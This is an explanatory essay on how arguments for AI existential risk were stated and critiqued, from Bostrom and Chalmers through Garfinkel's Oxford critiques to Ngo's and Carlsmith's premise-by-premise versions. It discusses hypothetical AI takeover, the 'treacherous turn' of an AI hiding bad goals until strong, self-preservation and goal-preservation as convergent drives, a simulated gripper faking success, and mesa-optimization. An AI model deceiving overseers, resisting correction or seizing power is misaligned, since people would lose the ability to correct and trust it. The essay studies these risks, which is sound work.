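# The push to state and check AI risk arguments premise by premise after the Oxford critiques

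## The classic argument and how it was stated before 2018

The classic argument for AI catastrophe is a chain of reasoning from the growth of machine intelligence to existential catastrophe, meaning an event, such as human extinction, that destroys or drastically and permanently reduces humanity's long-term potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, developed it in a series of essays, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). From 2018, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's own institute at Oxford, complained that the published case relied on loosely defined concepts and that too few people had checked it. Others then rewrote it as a list of premises with a probability on each. How much the rewriting added depends on how explicit the original argument was, and parts of it were more explicit than the critics suggested.

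### The argument in four steps

In the classic argument, an AI system becomes far more capable than people, and its goals may differ from theirs. Power would help it reach almost any goal, so it acts to gain power before anyone can correct it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's position after that to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

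The first step comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every such activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that self-improvement past a critical point would reach superintelligence in weeks or less, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes this line as representative. Bostrom allowed for a wider range. He thought it highly likely that a takeoff would be either fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, lasting months or years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in Bostrom's growth model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,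 has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

A sudden jump in AI capability far above the earlier trend is a discontinuity. Its job in the argument is to take away time. If capability climbs gradually, people may meet weak versions of the problem first and learn from them; if it leaps, the first serious mistake may also be the last. (The Oxford critics would later ask how much of the case survives without the leap.)

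The second step relies on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have, so a brilliant agent and a dim one might want the same thing. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately silly examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is hard to reject on that definition, since skill at finding means does not settle which ends to pursue. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* gives the more familiar example of brilliant people who did evil, among them the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and Ted Kaczynski. But Bostrom regards human minds as a small cluster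 in the space of possible minds, so these examples illustrate the thesis more than they support it.

David Hume held that reason does not dictate values, while Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then very intelligent machines might also turn out to be very moral. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could still hold, because a superb planner might lack whatever other faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

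However, orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, so a warning also needs a claim about what is likely. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, and elsewhere in the paper he adds that a machine valuing only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with humane values. The warning relies heavily on this extra claim, but he argues for it only briefly. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2015 that human intentions and training methods constrain the goals of real systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini take seriously the point that orthogonality could be true of minds in general but irrelevant to the ones people actually make.

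Bostrom's third step, instrumental convergence, is meant to explain why even a machine that counts sand could be dangerous. He argues that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power, and he names five. An agent that still exists later can keep working on its goal (self-preservation), but it will do so only if it still has that goal (goal-content integrity). The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which help with nearly any goal. Even a modest goal gives no obvious stopping point. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, and if nothing else competed for its attention, it would keep acquiring the means to check. Philosophers have since stated the thesis more precisely, and their versions support some of the five means better than others.

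The last step is about when a system with bad values would reveal them. Bostrom says that a system has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. Before that point, people could switch off or reprogram a misbehaving system. A clever enough system would know this, so Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which the system cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. Goertzel expects the opposite. He argues that keeping up a web of lies is difficult and that a machine with bad values would give itself away while it was still too stupid to hide them. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, named Goertzel's prediction the "sordid stumble" and thought it much more plausible than the treacherous turn.

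This step also relies on a unitary agent, meaning a single AI system that pursues one set of goals, as opposed to many systems or services. Nobody could stop a system far ahead of all others, but several at about the same level might check each other. Bostrom acknowledged in his 2012 paper that other powerful agents complicate the reasons for grabbing resources in ways that nobody fully understands and that may be important qualifications.

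### Chalmers's numbered premises

Two years before that paper, the philosopher David Chalmers had already put the first step into the form that logicians use. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

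1. Barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers defined the term this way because the conclusion would be trivially true if "defeater" covered everything that might prevent superintelligence.

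An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Chalmers's argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise and say which. He gave this as his reason for writing the argument out, since readers can then see what opponents need to deny and judge what denying it would entail. But a valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion.

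The benefit of laying out the argument in premises is clearest at premise 3. Chalmers supports this premise by supposing that each generation of machines designs a successor that is better by at least the same proportion. He calls this the proportionality thesis and names it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. With gains of 10 percent a generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns. If the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Whether the process leads to superintelligence or only to a slightly better machine therefore depends on this one assumption, which is easy to miss in Good's prose.

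Chalmers attached a number only to the first premise. His subjective probability of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhere over one half. His numbered argument stops at superintelligence. He also says that a powerful system with the wrong values would mean disaster by human standards, but he doesn't set that out in numbered premises. *The Singularity: A Reply* is his response to a symposium of 26 contributions on the argument. In the same period, *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, divided the wider case into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. It called identifying and clarifying the premises behind each an important area of research, at least six years before the Oxford critics made the same demand.

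Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covered each of the four steps in far more detail than Chalmers had. Miles Brundage, in a review, judged the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. But it does not give a probability for each step. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the reasoning, gives the central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". Readers who put the whole risk at 5 percent or at 80 percent could accept that wording.

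### Fault trees and the arithmetic of steps

Engineers in the nuclear industry had long used fault trees for this kind of problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a fault tree as starting from a failure and working backwards to its causes. The events that could cause each event appear below it, joined by a gate. An AND gate means all of them must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. A model built only on AND gates is conjunctive, and one in which any of several conditions is enough is disjunctive.

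Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for the classic argument. They put six conditions under the catastrophe, all joined by AND. Superintelligence must be possible through self-improvement, someone must build a "seed AI" capable of it, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the machine safe goals must also fail, the machine must not make its goals safe by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting. The tree also has OR gates lower down, where either of two options is enough, such as a seed AI with a new design or one that copies a human brain.

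Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to their tree because doing so rigorously would have taken research they had not done. Drawing it was still informative, because it raised the question of whether each gate was an AND or an OR. They list four kinds of safety measure that designers might build in beforehand: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and a catch-all for the rest. Nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or all would be needed, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose that each measure fails half the time, independently of the others. If any one is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, about 6 percent of the time. If all four are needed, safety fails about 94 percent of the time. Elsewhere, their text says that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but the next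 sentence requires both failures, an ambiguity that can persist in prose for years. The approach is still in use, and Luuk cites their tree in setting out a six-condition chain for fast takeoff.

Putting numbers on an AND gate requires one rule of probability. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B in just those cases where A is true. For three events the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

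A woman is travelling to a wedding. Her train is on time with probability 0.8. If it is, she catches the connecting bus with probability 0.9, and if she catches the bus, she arrives before the ceremony with probability 0.95. The probability that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68 percent.

One way to misuse this calculation is to multiply the overall chances of each event, which counts the late train again at every step. Suppose she still has a 0.2 chance of catching the bus if the train is late, and a 0.1 chance of a lift that gets her there in time if she misses the bus. Her overall chance of catching the bus is then 0.76, and her overall chance of arriving in time is about 0.75. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.76 × 0.75 gives about 45 percent for the three events together, but the right answer is 68 percent. Another misuse is to treat the 68 percent as her total chance of making the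 wedding. It is only her chance of making it in the planned way, and the chance that she makes it by catching the bus after a late train or by getting a lift adds about six points.

Baum and colleagues assigned probabilities to the tree's six conditions. They set three to 1 for convenience and estimated the other three twice, once from Bostrom's arguments and once from Goertzel's. They then combined the two sets of estimates, weighting them by how persuasive they found each man on each point.

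| Condition | Reading of Bostrom | Reading of Goertzel | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

They multiply the figures without saying whether each is conditional on the ones before it. By their own account, strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also keep the machine from learning what people value, which makes unsafe goals more likely. Containment would therefore tend to fail where confinement was loose and the machine had learned more about human values. For anyone unsure how strict confinement will be, the probability of unsafe goals should be lower given that containment has failed, so the plain product overstates the risk.

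Baum and colleagues assumed a probability of 1 that a seed AI would be built, but expected a careful estimate to be well below that. They also warned that several of their other figures might be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bostrom had not given a probability for any of the three conditions, so the 0.51 is their reconstruction of what his arguments imply.

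## What the Oxford critics asked for, 2018 to 2020

Reconstructions of that kind were rare. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), told a London audience in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that almost nobody had examined the case for AI catastrophe in detail. His listeners were effective altruists, people who try to work out which uses of money and careers do the most good. Only about 5 percent of grants from Open Philanthropy, the movement's leading funder, went to AI risk. But a growing number of people were changing careers because of it, and Garfinkel thought it a good time to ask whether their original reasons still held.

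### Importance without leverage

Garfinkel starts from an argument much looser than Bostrom's: the far future matters most, technology will make it very different from the present, and AI will probably change it more than most technologies will, so people who care about the future should work on AI. He mostly accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything a person early in their development could have done to make them turn out better in the long run. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well would have had little idea where to begin. Such a person needs leverage, by which Garfinkel means something whose outcome is still open and, once settled, will last far into the future.

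He considered three ways that work on AI might affect the very long run. First, AI might make war between great powers more likely, but few people had studied whether it would, and even a mid-sized war might not matter in the very long run. Second, decisions about AI might lock in certain values or institutions. However, apart from the major religions, few human choices have lasted for even hundreds of years, and the people who made them could rarely have foreseen which choice was best. The third was preventing an accident with a very powerful system, the subject of the classic argument.

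An audience member objected that AI differs from steam power because it is a problem-solving machine. Garfinkel partly agreed. He said people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But if that took a thousand years, he said, people alive now would have little control over how it went.

Garfinkel found little written about the risk of AI accidents beyond *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and just as little written criticism of the argument. Many AI researchers who heard a summary of it found it implausible, but hardly any had explained in writing, point by point, where it went wrong. Garfinkel thought their reaction deserved some weight anyway.

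Garfinkel also complained that the arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimization power", "general intelligence" and "goals". In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), a long interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained why this is a problem, using the example of Zeno, who argued in ancient Greece that motion is impossible. Everyone could tell that Zeno was wrong, but by Garfinkel's account nobody could say exactly why until about 1900, because the explanation needed mathematical concepts that Zeno's readers lacked. If Zeno's conclusion had been less absurd, people might never have looked for the mistake. The lack of a good written refutation is therefore weak evidence that an argument built on vague concepts is sound.

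His most specific complaint was about the thought experiments. In the standard one, a paperclip manufacturer finds a machine that is already superintelligent and gives it the goal "maximize paperclip production". In machine learning the order is roughly reversed, since developers first choose what feedback to give, and the system becomes capable as they train it on that feedback. The story also depends on human preferences being too subtle to write down, but machines learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can write down a rule for that either.

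The comparison with faces is limited because a machine could learn exactly what people want and still not have it as a goal. Some of the old argument also does fit machine learning. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel's 2020 question-and-answer thread, a commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a reward, just as Bostrom's agents do. Garfinkel agreed that instrumental convergence applies to such systems. But he saw no realistic counterpart to the machine that takes an English command literally, because people who train a system to follow commands will reward sensible readings of them.

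### Justification drift

Garfinkel also worried about "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for the interest keep changing. He compared this to a car's check-engine light because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning. When an audience member asked whether he had seen it happen, he offered himself as an example. He had come to the subject through concern about accidents and now worried relatively more about political instability. He had also met technical researchers who used to fear an intelligence explosion and were still worried, but for reasons that no longer depended on one.

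Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, with 8 points from scenarios with a sudden jump in capability and 2 from everything else. If she then decides that a sudden jump is only a quarter as likely as she had thought, her total should fall to 4 percent. If it stays at 10, either she has found new arguments that add 6 points or the sudden jump was never her real reason for the estimate.

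*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a forum reply to the talk, calls the point apt and applies it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, whose case seemed to depend more and more on newer ideas about how training can go wrong. A community's reasons can also change because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. One commenter in Garfinkel's thread remembered hearing as early as summer 2017 that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model", but thought that most people with considered views had kept them while younger researchers with other views joined. Garfinkel remembered it differently. He was confident that average views had shifted over three years, but could not fully explain why, since many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier.

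Only a written record of what particular people believed, and why, could settle a dispute like this, and there was very little of one. (Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2021 report restated the case in premises, also had an answer to the charge of drift.)

### What later arguments dropped

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he worked on while at FHI, described the change in more detail. He found that Bostrom's case locates the danger in the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend), assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that existential catastrophe is likely. Newer arguments had dropped at least one of these three features.

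| Argument | Is alignment the source of the risk? | Does it need a discontinuity? | Is the harm existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Yes, and likely |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | Yes | No | Left open |
| Misuse, great-power war, values eroded by competition | No | Not crucially | Rarely |

According to Adamczewski, Bostrom needs the discontinuity to explain how one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, why people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and why a treacherous turn is likely. Anyone who gives up the discontinuity has to support each of these claims another way or drop it.

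Christiano and Grace, two researchers who write about the future of AI, describe a version of the risk that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability. In their version, companies and governments gradually put misaligned systems to work throughout the economy, and human values slowly lose their influence over what happens. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary explained that one AI must be far ahead of the next-best AI to take over the world, but AIs in general only have to be far ahead of people for people to lose control to them. Ten companies could have ten equally capable systems, none able to dominate the others but all much more capable than any human.

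Adamczewski's commenters gave two reasons why people might not fix the systems early, while the mistakes were small. The first was that an early system might be visibly misaligned but still useful enough to keep, since "aligned enough" will do when a system is weak. The second was a scenario of worsening accidents over decades. Each accident sets off a political fight, some countries ban the research, others speed it up because they believe smarter systems will be easier to align, and eventually one accident is too big. The commenter who described this scenario felt confident only about a takeoff that lasted 200 years. Both accounts are coherent, but neither includes evidence that people would respond so badly.

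Misuse, war and competition, in the bottom row of the table, are reasons to worry about many powerful technologies, and Adamczewski judged that the harm would rarely be existential in scale. He also observed that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. Garfinkel said much the same to Lempel and colleagues. He disagreed with much of the rigorous material, and the material he found more plausible amounted to a few blog posts.

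One reader questioned whether the old argument needed a discontinuity to be likely. This reader thought that many people persuaded by the argument put the chance of a discontinuity well below 50 percent and still considered it worth preparing for. If so, a critic who wants to change their minds has to show that a discontinuity is too unlikely to be worth preparing for, and nobody can judge that until both sides give a number.

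### Two kinds of jump

The term "discontinuity" was ambiguous. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Under "sudden emergence", AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a single leap produces an extremely capable system. Under "explosive aftermath", AGI rapidly becomes far more capable once it exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the term as a jump *to* AGI rather than *from* it and notes that people who talk of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

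Good and Chalmers had both argued about what would happen after advanced AI arrived. But many accounts of the danger also take for granted how it would arrive, in a scenario that Garfinkel, borrowing a phrase from Yudkowsky, calls the "brain in a box". For years, AI consists of narrow tools that don't change the world much. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, someone ends up with a single system that has roughly human abilities across the board, like a human brain on a computer. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he could not remember anything in *Superintelligence* that directly compared this path with a smoother one.

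On the smoother path, AI systems take over more tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it is already much better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems exist. This makes an intelligence explosion harder to start. Designing a computer chip, for example, involves many different tasks, and if AI takes these over a few at a time, research doesn't go from human to automatic in any particular year. Lempel suggested that the explosion might begin when one AI could contribute more to AI research than all the others put together. Garfinkel replied that such an AI could exist only if a large jump had already happened.

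Garfinkel knew of three reasons that people gave for expecting sudden emergence. He took the analogy with human evolution most seriously. Our ancestors and chimpanzees could make only crude tools, and relatively few generations later people went to the moon. If AI development retraced that path over a century, almost nothing might happen until the last year. Other people, Yudkowsky among them, expected one great insight to make the sudden advance possible. A third group argued from computing power. They reasoned that if AI needs about as much as the brain uses, and computers will soon supply that much, then human-level AI must be close. Since the field was still far from that level, they concluded that it must be about to advance suddenly. Garfinkel had never seen more than about a page on the evolutionary analogy, and he gave these arguments little weight until someone wrote them out. One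 reader had complained that he should instead give an argument weight until someone refuted it.

Instead of these arguments, he relied on the general record of technology, which he took to be mostly continuous. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, supports him. It found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem rare, and it called the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". But the base rate is disputed. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a commenter who had checked 50 technologies reported that big discontinuities were much more common than the 5 percent that participants kept citing. The rate depends heavily on which technologies and measures a person picks, and on how large a jump must be to count as big.

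Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump, of the kind the classic arguments describe, below 10 percent, though he called the figure somewhat made up.

Whether explosive growth would follow remains a separate question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth to infinity by a fixed date, which happens at 18 months in Bostrom's model, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite, so an explosion would still be possible without infinite growth.

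### What gradual progress changes

If progress is gradual, people can see more of what is coming. A brain in a box might arrive as unexpectedly as a mathematical proof, but computers don't become 10,000 times faster in a day. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel admitted that foresight doesn't guarantee action, and gave climate change as an example. He still thought people were much better off knowing about it in advance than they would be if the climate changed overnight.

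Gradual progress also means smaller failures before larger ones. Developers would see weak systems misbehave, try remedies, and learn which ones still work on stronger systems. They would also have better AI tools for checking other AI systems, a point Garfinkel credits to Eric Drexler, a colleague at FHI.

Lempel raised the obvious objection, the treacherous turn. Garfinkel gave an answer similar to Goertzel's "sordid stumble", that before any system can deceive people well enough to destroy the world, many others will have tried to deceive them and failed. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to look as if it was holding an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. Lempel then asked whether systems might start lying only once they were good at it. Garfinkel replied that even a lie that works 90 percent of the time will fail somewhere if enough systems try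 it. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because fifty copies of one system facing the same test may all pass or all fail.

His case also conflates continuous progress with slow progress. Christiano's version of gradual progress has AI that could make the economy grow by 50 percent a year before there is AI that could make it grow by 100 percent, and he expects the gap between them to be years. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that progress is continuous as long as it contains no sudden jumps, however fast it is. A capability that doubles every month follows a smooth curve, and after a year it is about 4,000 times what it was. At that rate, continuity is little help to someone who needs most of a year to fix a problem.

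Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on having enough time between the first clear warning and the first system that could do irreversible harm. He addressed speed separately, giving at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually start to change radically faster than it does now. If it did, he put the chance of the switch taking two years or less at under 5 percent. He said he didn't really know where these numbers came from.

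In Garfinkel's thread, a commenter named Elliot asked whether a lead of a few months might be enough for one group's AGI to get far ahead, and whether several misaligned AGIs would be any safer than one. Garfinkel was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get that far ahead, but he shared Elliot's doubt that several would be safer. He wrote that people shouldn't count on rival AIs to keep each other in check, just as gorillas shouldn't count on rival human communities to do so. He saw the benefit of gradual progress as the chance to learn from mistakes, and thought having many systems did little good if most of them were dangerous.

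Garfinkel accepted that if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, the people who shaped it would have enormous influence over the future. He thought it plausible that safety researchers should concentrate on scenarios like the brain in a box, even though they were unlikely, because research might help most there. The idea made him uncomfortable, for reasons he had not fully worked out.

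### Drexler's services

Even the smoother path eventually leads to very general systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned whether such systems would matter much. He proposed a large collection of AI services, most of them specialised, as an alternative to the unitary agent. Together they might do everything a superintelligence could, but none would need broad abilities or goals of its own.

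Garfinkel outlined to Lempel and colleagues three reasons why AI systems might stay specialised. Most AI systems were specialised at the time, and developers found it easier to build one that played a single Atari game well than one that played them all. Specialisation also tends to increase with complexity. Larger organisms have more specialised cells, and workers on an assembly line each do one small part of the job. Finally, if general systems are the dangerous ones, careful developers have a reason to choose narrow ones. The first reason has held up least well, since a single language model now does many jobs that used to need separate systems.

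Elliot objected that somebody has to direct all these services, a job now done by a person or a group of people. The whole collection would work better if a faster and more intelligent machine directed it, so somebody would want to make that change, and the result would again be a general agent. Garfinkel thought it plausible that general systems would be especially useful as managers, but he wasn't sure, since a system might be very good at deciding how much computing power each training run should get and be able to do almost nothing else. He also expected management to be automated in stages, if it was automated at all.

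Drexler's model shows that the classic argument had assumed a unitary agent without defending that assumption against a developed alternative, though the model does not establish that such an agent is impossible or even unlikely.

### Most designs and likely designs

Garfinkel reconstructed the argument from instrumental convergence for Lempel and colleagues. The argument is that an advanced AI will pursue some goal very effectively, and most goals, pursued that effectively, lead to terrible behaviour, so there is a good chance that people will build an AI that behaves terribly. Garfinkel objects to inferring what the actual design will probably be like from what most possible designs are like.

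Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, only one of the 2^100 arrangements has every window closed. Planes still fly with their windows closed, because the people who build them don't choose at random.

The same point can be put in numbers. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 possible AI designs are dangerous. If developers are equally likely to arrive at any design, the chance of a dangerous one is 99.9 percent. Now suppose that the way they work makes each safe design a million times as likely as each dangerous one. The chance of a dangerous design is then

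999 / (999 + 1,000,000), or about 0.1 percent.

The share of dangerous designs is the same in both cases, but the process differs in how strongly it favours safe ones. An argument about risk therefore has to establish the strength of that tendency.

Garfinkel thought the process would favour them quite strongly, partly because goals and abilities develop together. For example, the programmers who wrote the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue made it try to win and made it good at winning in the same lines of code. Orthogonality can instead make it sound as if engineers will first build an intelligence and then have to find a goal for it before some deadline. In another example, a simulated cleaning robot is rewarded only for removing dust. As it improves, it starts tearing open cushions and throwing out dusty valuables. Its developers will notice the problem before it has learned to work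 a doorknob, long before it could threaten anyone.

This works best for mistakes that are easy to see. Garfinkel acknowledged an "unhappy valley", in which a system behaves well enough for people to use it but still has the wrong goals. An AI that plans cities might stay there for years, because the effects of a bad city plan are hard to judge. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had recently described a more troubling possibility, which they called mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that does well on its feedback while pursuing some other goal. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Garfinkel said he didn't properly understand the argument and that it was still tenuous, but he thought many safety researchers would answer him with it. The argument does expose a weakness in the example of the aeroplane windows, because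 good behaviour in training doesn't show what goal produced it, whereas anyone on the ground can check that the windows are closed.

Commenters in Garfinkel's thread also used his own points against him. Elliot argued that willingness to gather power makes an AI more effective, so competition between developers might favour the dangerous designs. Another commenter asked what would happen if goals and abilities did develop together but developers could only produce the wrong goals. Garfinkel answered that no sane person would then have a reason to build the system. The remaining possibilities were states building it as a doomsday weapon and groups that wanted to destroy the world, both of which he considered unlikely. His answer assumes that developers would know the goals were wrong, which mesa-optimization puts in doubt.

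### Flawed or overextended

Some readers felt that the critics had claimed too much credit. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected to a slide that seemed to imply nobody had noticed these problems before. He had written about several of them himself. Garfinkel said he hadn't meant to imply this, and named Grace and the economist Robin Hanson as earlier critics. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had argued that AI would advance through many small improvements and more computing power. Garfinkel told Lempel he found it a bit mysterious that the earlier criticisms had not had much effect.

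Sammy Martin, another participant in the thread, disagreed with calling the old arguments "wrong". He thought people had applied correct abstract claims too literally. He considered orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventual fast progress all true and necessary to any argument for AI risk, but thought each needed further premises before it applied to real systems. He compared the classic argument to the early stage of a science, when researchers have a rough picture and fill in the details later.

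Garfinkel accepted most of this. He objected to treating the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as nearly sufficient for a high level of risk, but he did not think either was false as usually stated. He made an exception for the classic arguments' premise that growth would speed up in a sudden, extreme and localised way, which is simply mistaken if growth doesn't do so. Readers of the original prose could not tell whether a premise was insufficient and needed another alongside it, or was false and had to be dropped.

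### The demands

The critics mainly asked people to write down their reasons. Garfinkel wanted researchers who worried about AI to publish their actual reasons for worrying, because he kept meeting people whose reasons were in private documents or only in their heads. He wanted sceptics to do the same, and when a sceptical doctoral student in London asked how to help, he said even a simple blog post would be useful. Adamczewski asked people to say which argument motivated them, because the answer affects how strong the case is and what work is worth doing. He said this would also prevent misunderstandings with outsiders.

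Private discussion had made the problem worse, because people assumed that somebody else had already checked the arguments and so nobody did. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary was reluctant to respond because they suspected that the text had already been discussed at length in private and that any point worth making had already been raised.

Garfinkel also named two arguments that he wanted examined more carefully. The first came from a blog post by Christiano on how AI might go wrong gradually. Hanson replied that this was what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone hires a worker whose interests differ from their own, and that nothing in the research on such problems suggests that smarter workers make them worse. Christiano answered, and the exchange petered out. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that if people were going to rest the case for existential risk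 on this argument, somebody ought to go through the economics properly. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson had done some of that by the time the interview came out. Garfinkel asked for a similar effort on evolution, to see whether we can learn anything about AI from the sudden rise of human intelligence. He said that when people write an argument down formally, they often discover a gap that they hadn't noticed in conversation.

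He did not think that the gaps showed the conclusion to be false. If a published proof contains a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, the theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the proof. His own confidence had fallen a long way, however. He thought existential accidents roughly a tenth as likely as he once had, and in the forum thread Garfinkel put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 percent. (He later put numbers on Carlsmith's premises as one of the report's reviewers.)

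He thought even that range was more than high enough to justify a great deal of work. In 2018 he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind, and he ranked both fields well above most others open to his audience. He would encourage a machine learning researcher interested in the far future to go into alignment, but he would not tell a biologist to abandon work on pandemics for it. In a remark he asked Lempel and colleagues to add after the interview, he estimated that making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance, and he said he thought the field deserved at least five times as much as the film.

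## The argument rewritten as premises with probabilities, 2019 to 2021

In a January 2019 essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo did some of the sorting that the Oxford critics wanted by separating six arguments that people tended to run together. One concerns a superintelligent machine that maximizes a single goal, as in *Superintelligence*. Another is that developers who reach AGI with present-day machine learning may not know how to make it do what they intend, whether or not it arrives suddenly. Another concerns misuse, and another is simply that AI will have large effects and therefore deserves attention. Garfinkel's objection about leverage counts against only this last argument.

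In the discussion of the essay, Ngo, who called himself a newcomer, wrote that researchers now talked less about AI that repeatedly improves itself and more about what happens as hardware scales up. He thought new people might have brought new arguments, or the original proponents might have changed their minds, and that either would be weak evidence against the importance of the field. But readers might also have misunderstood the proponents, or the proponents might have stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others.

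By 2020 Ngo had set out one main line of reasoning, the "second species" argument. People control the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals, so if they build something more intelligent than themselves they may lose that control. He gave it four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
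3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo also ranked the premises by how confident he was in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident in premise 1, then 4, 3 and 2. People can share this ranking and still disagree widely about how likely all four premises are to be true. Someone who gives premises 1 to 4 probabilities of 95, 80, 85 and 90 percent gets 58 percent for all four together, while someone who gives them 40, 10, 20 and 30 percent gets about a quarter of 1 percent.

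In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, gave six premises and his credence in each, meaning his subjective probability that it is true. Every premise has a deadline of 2070, so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He described Ngo's 2020 analysis as probably the closest to his own.

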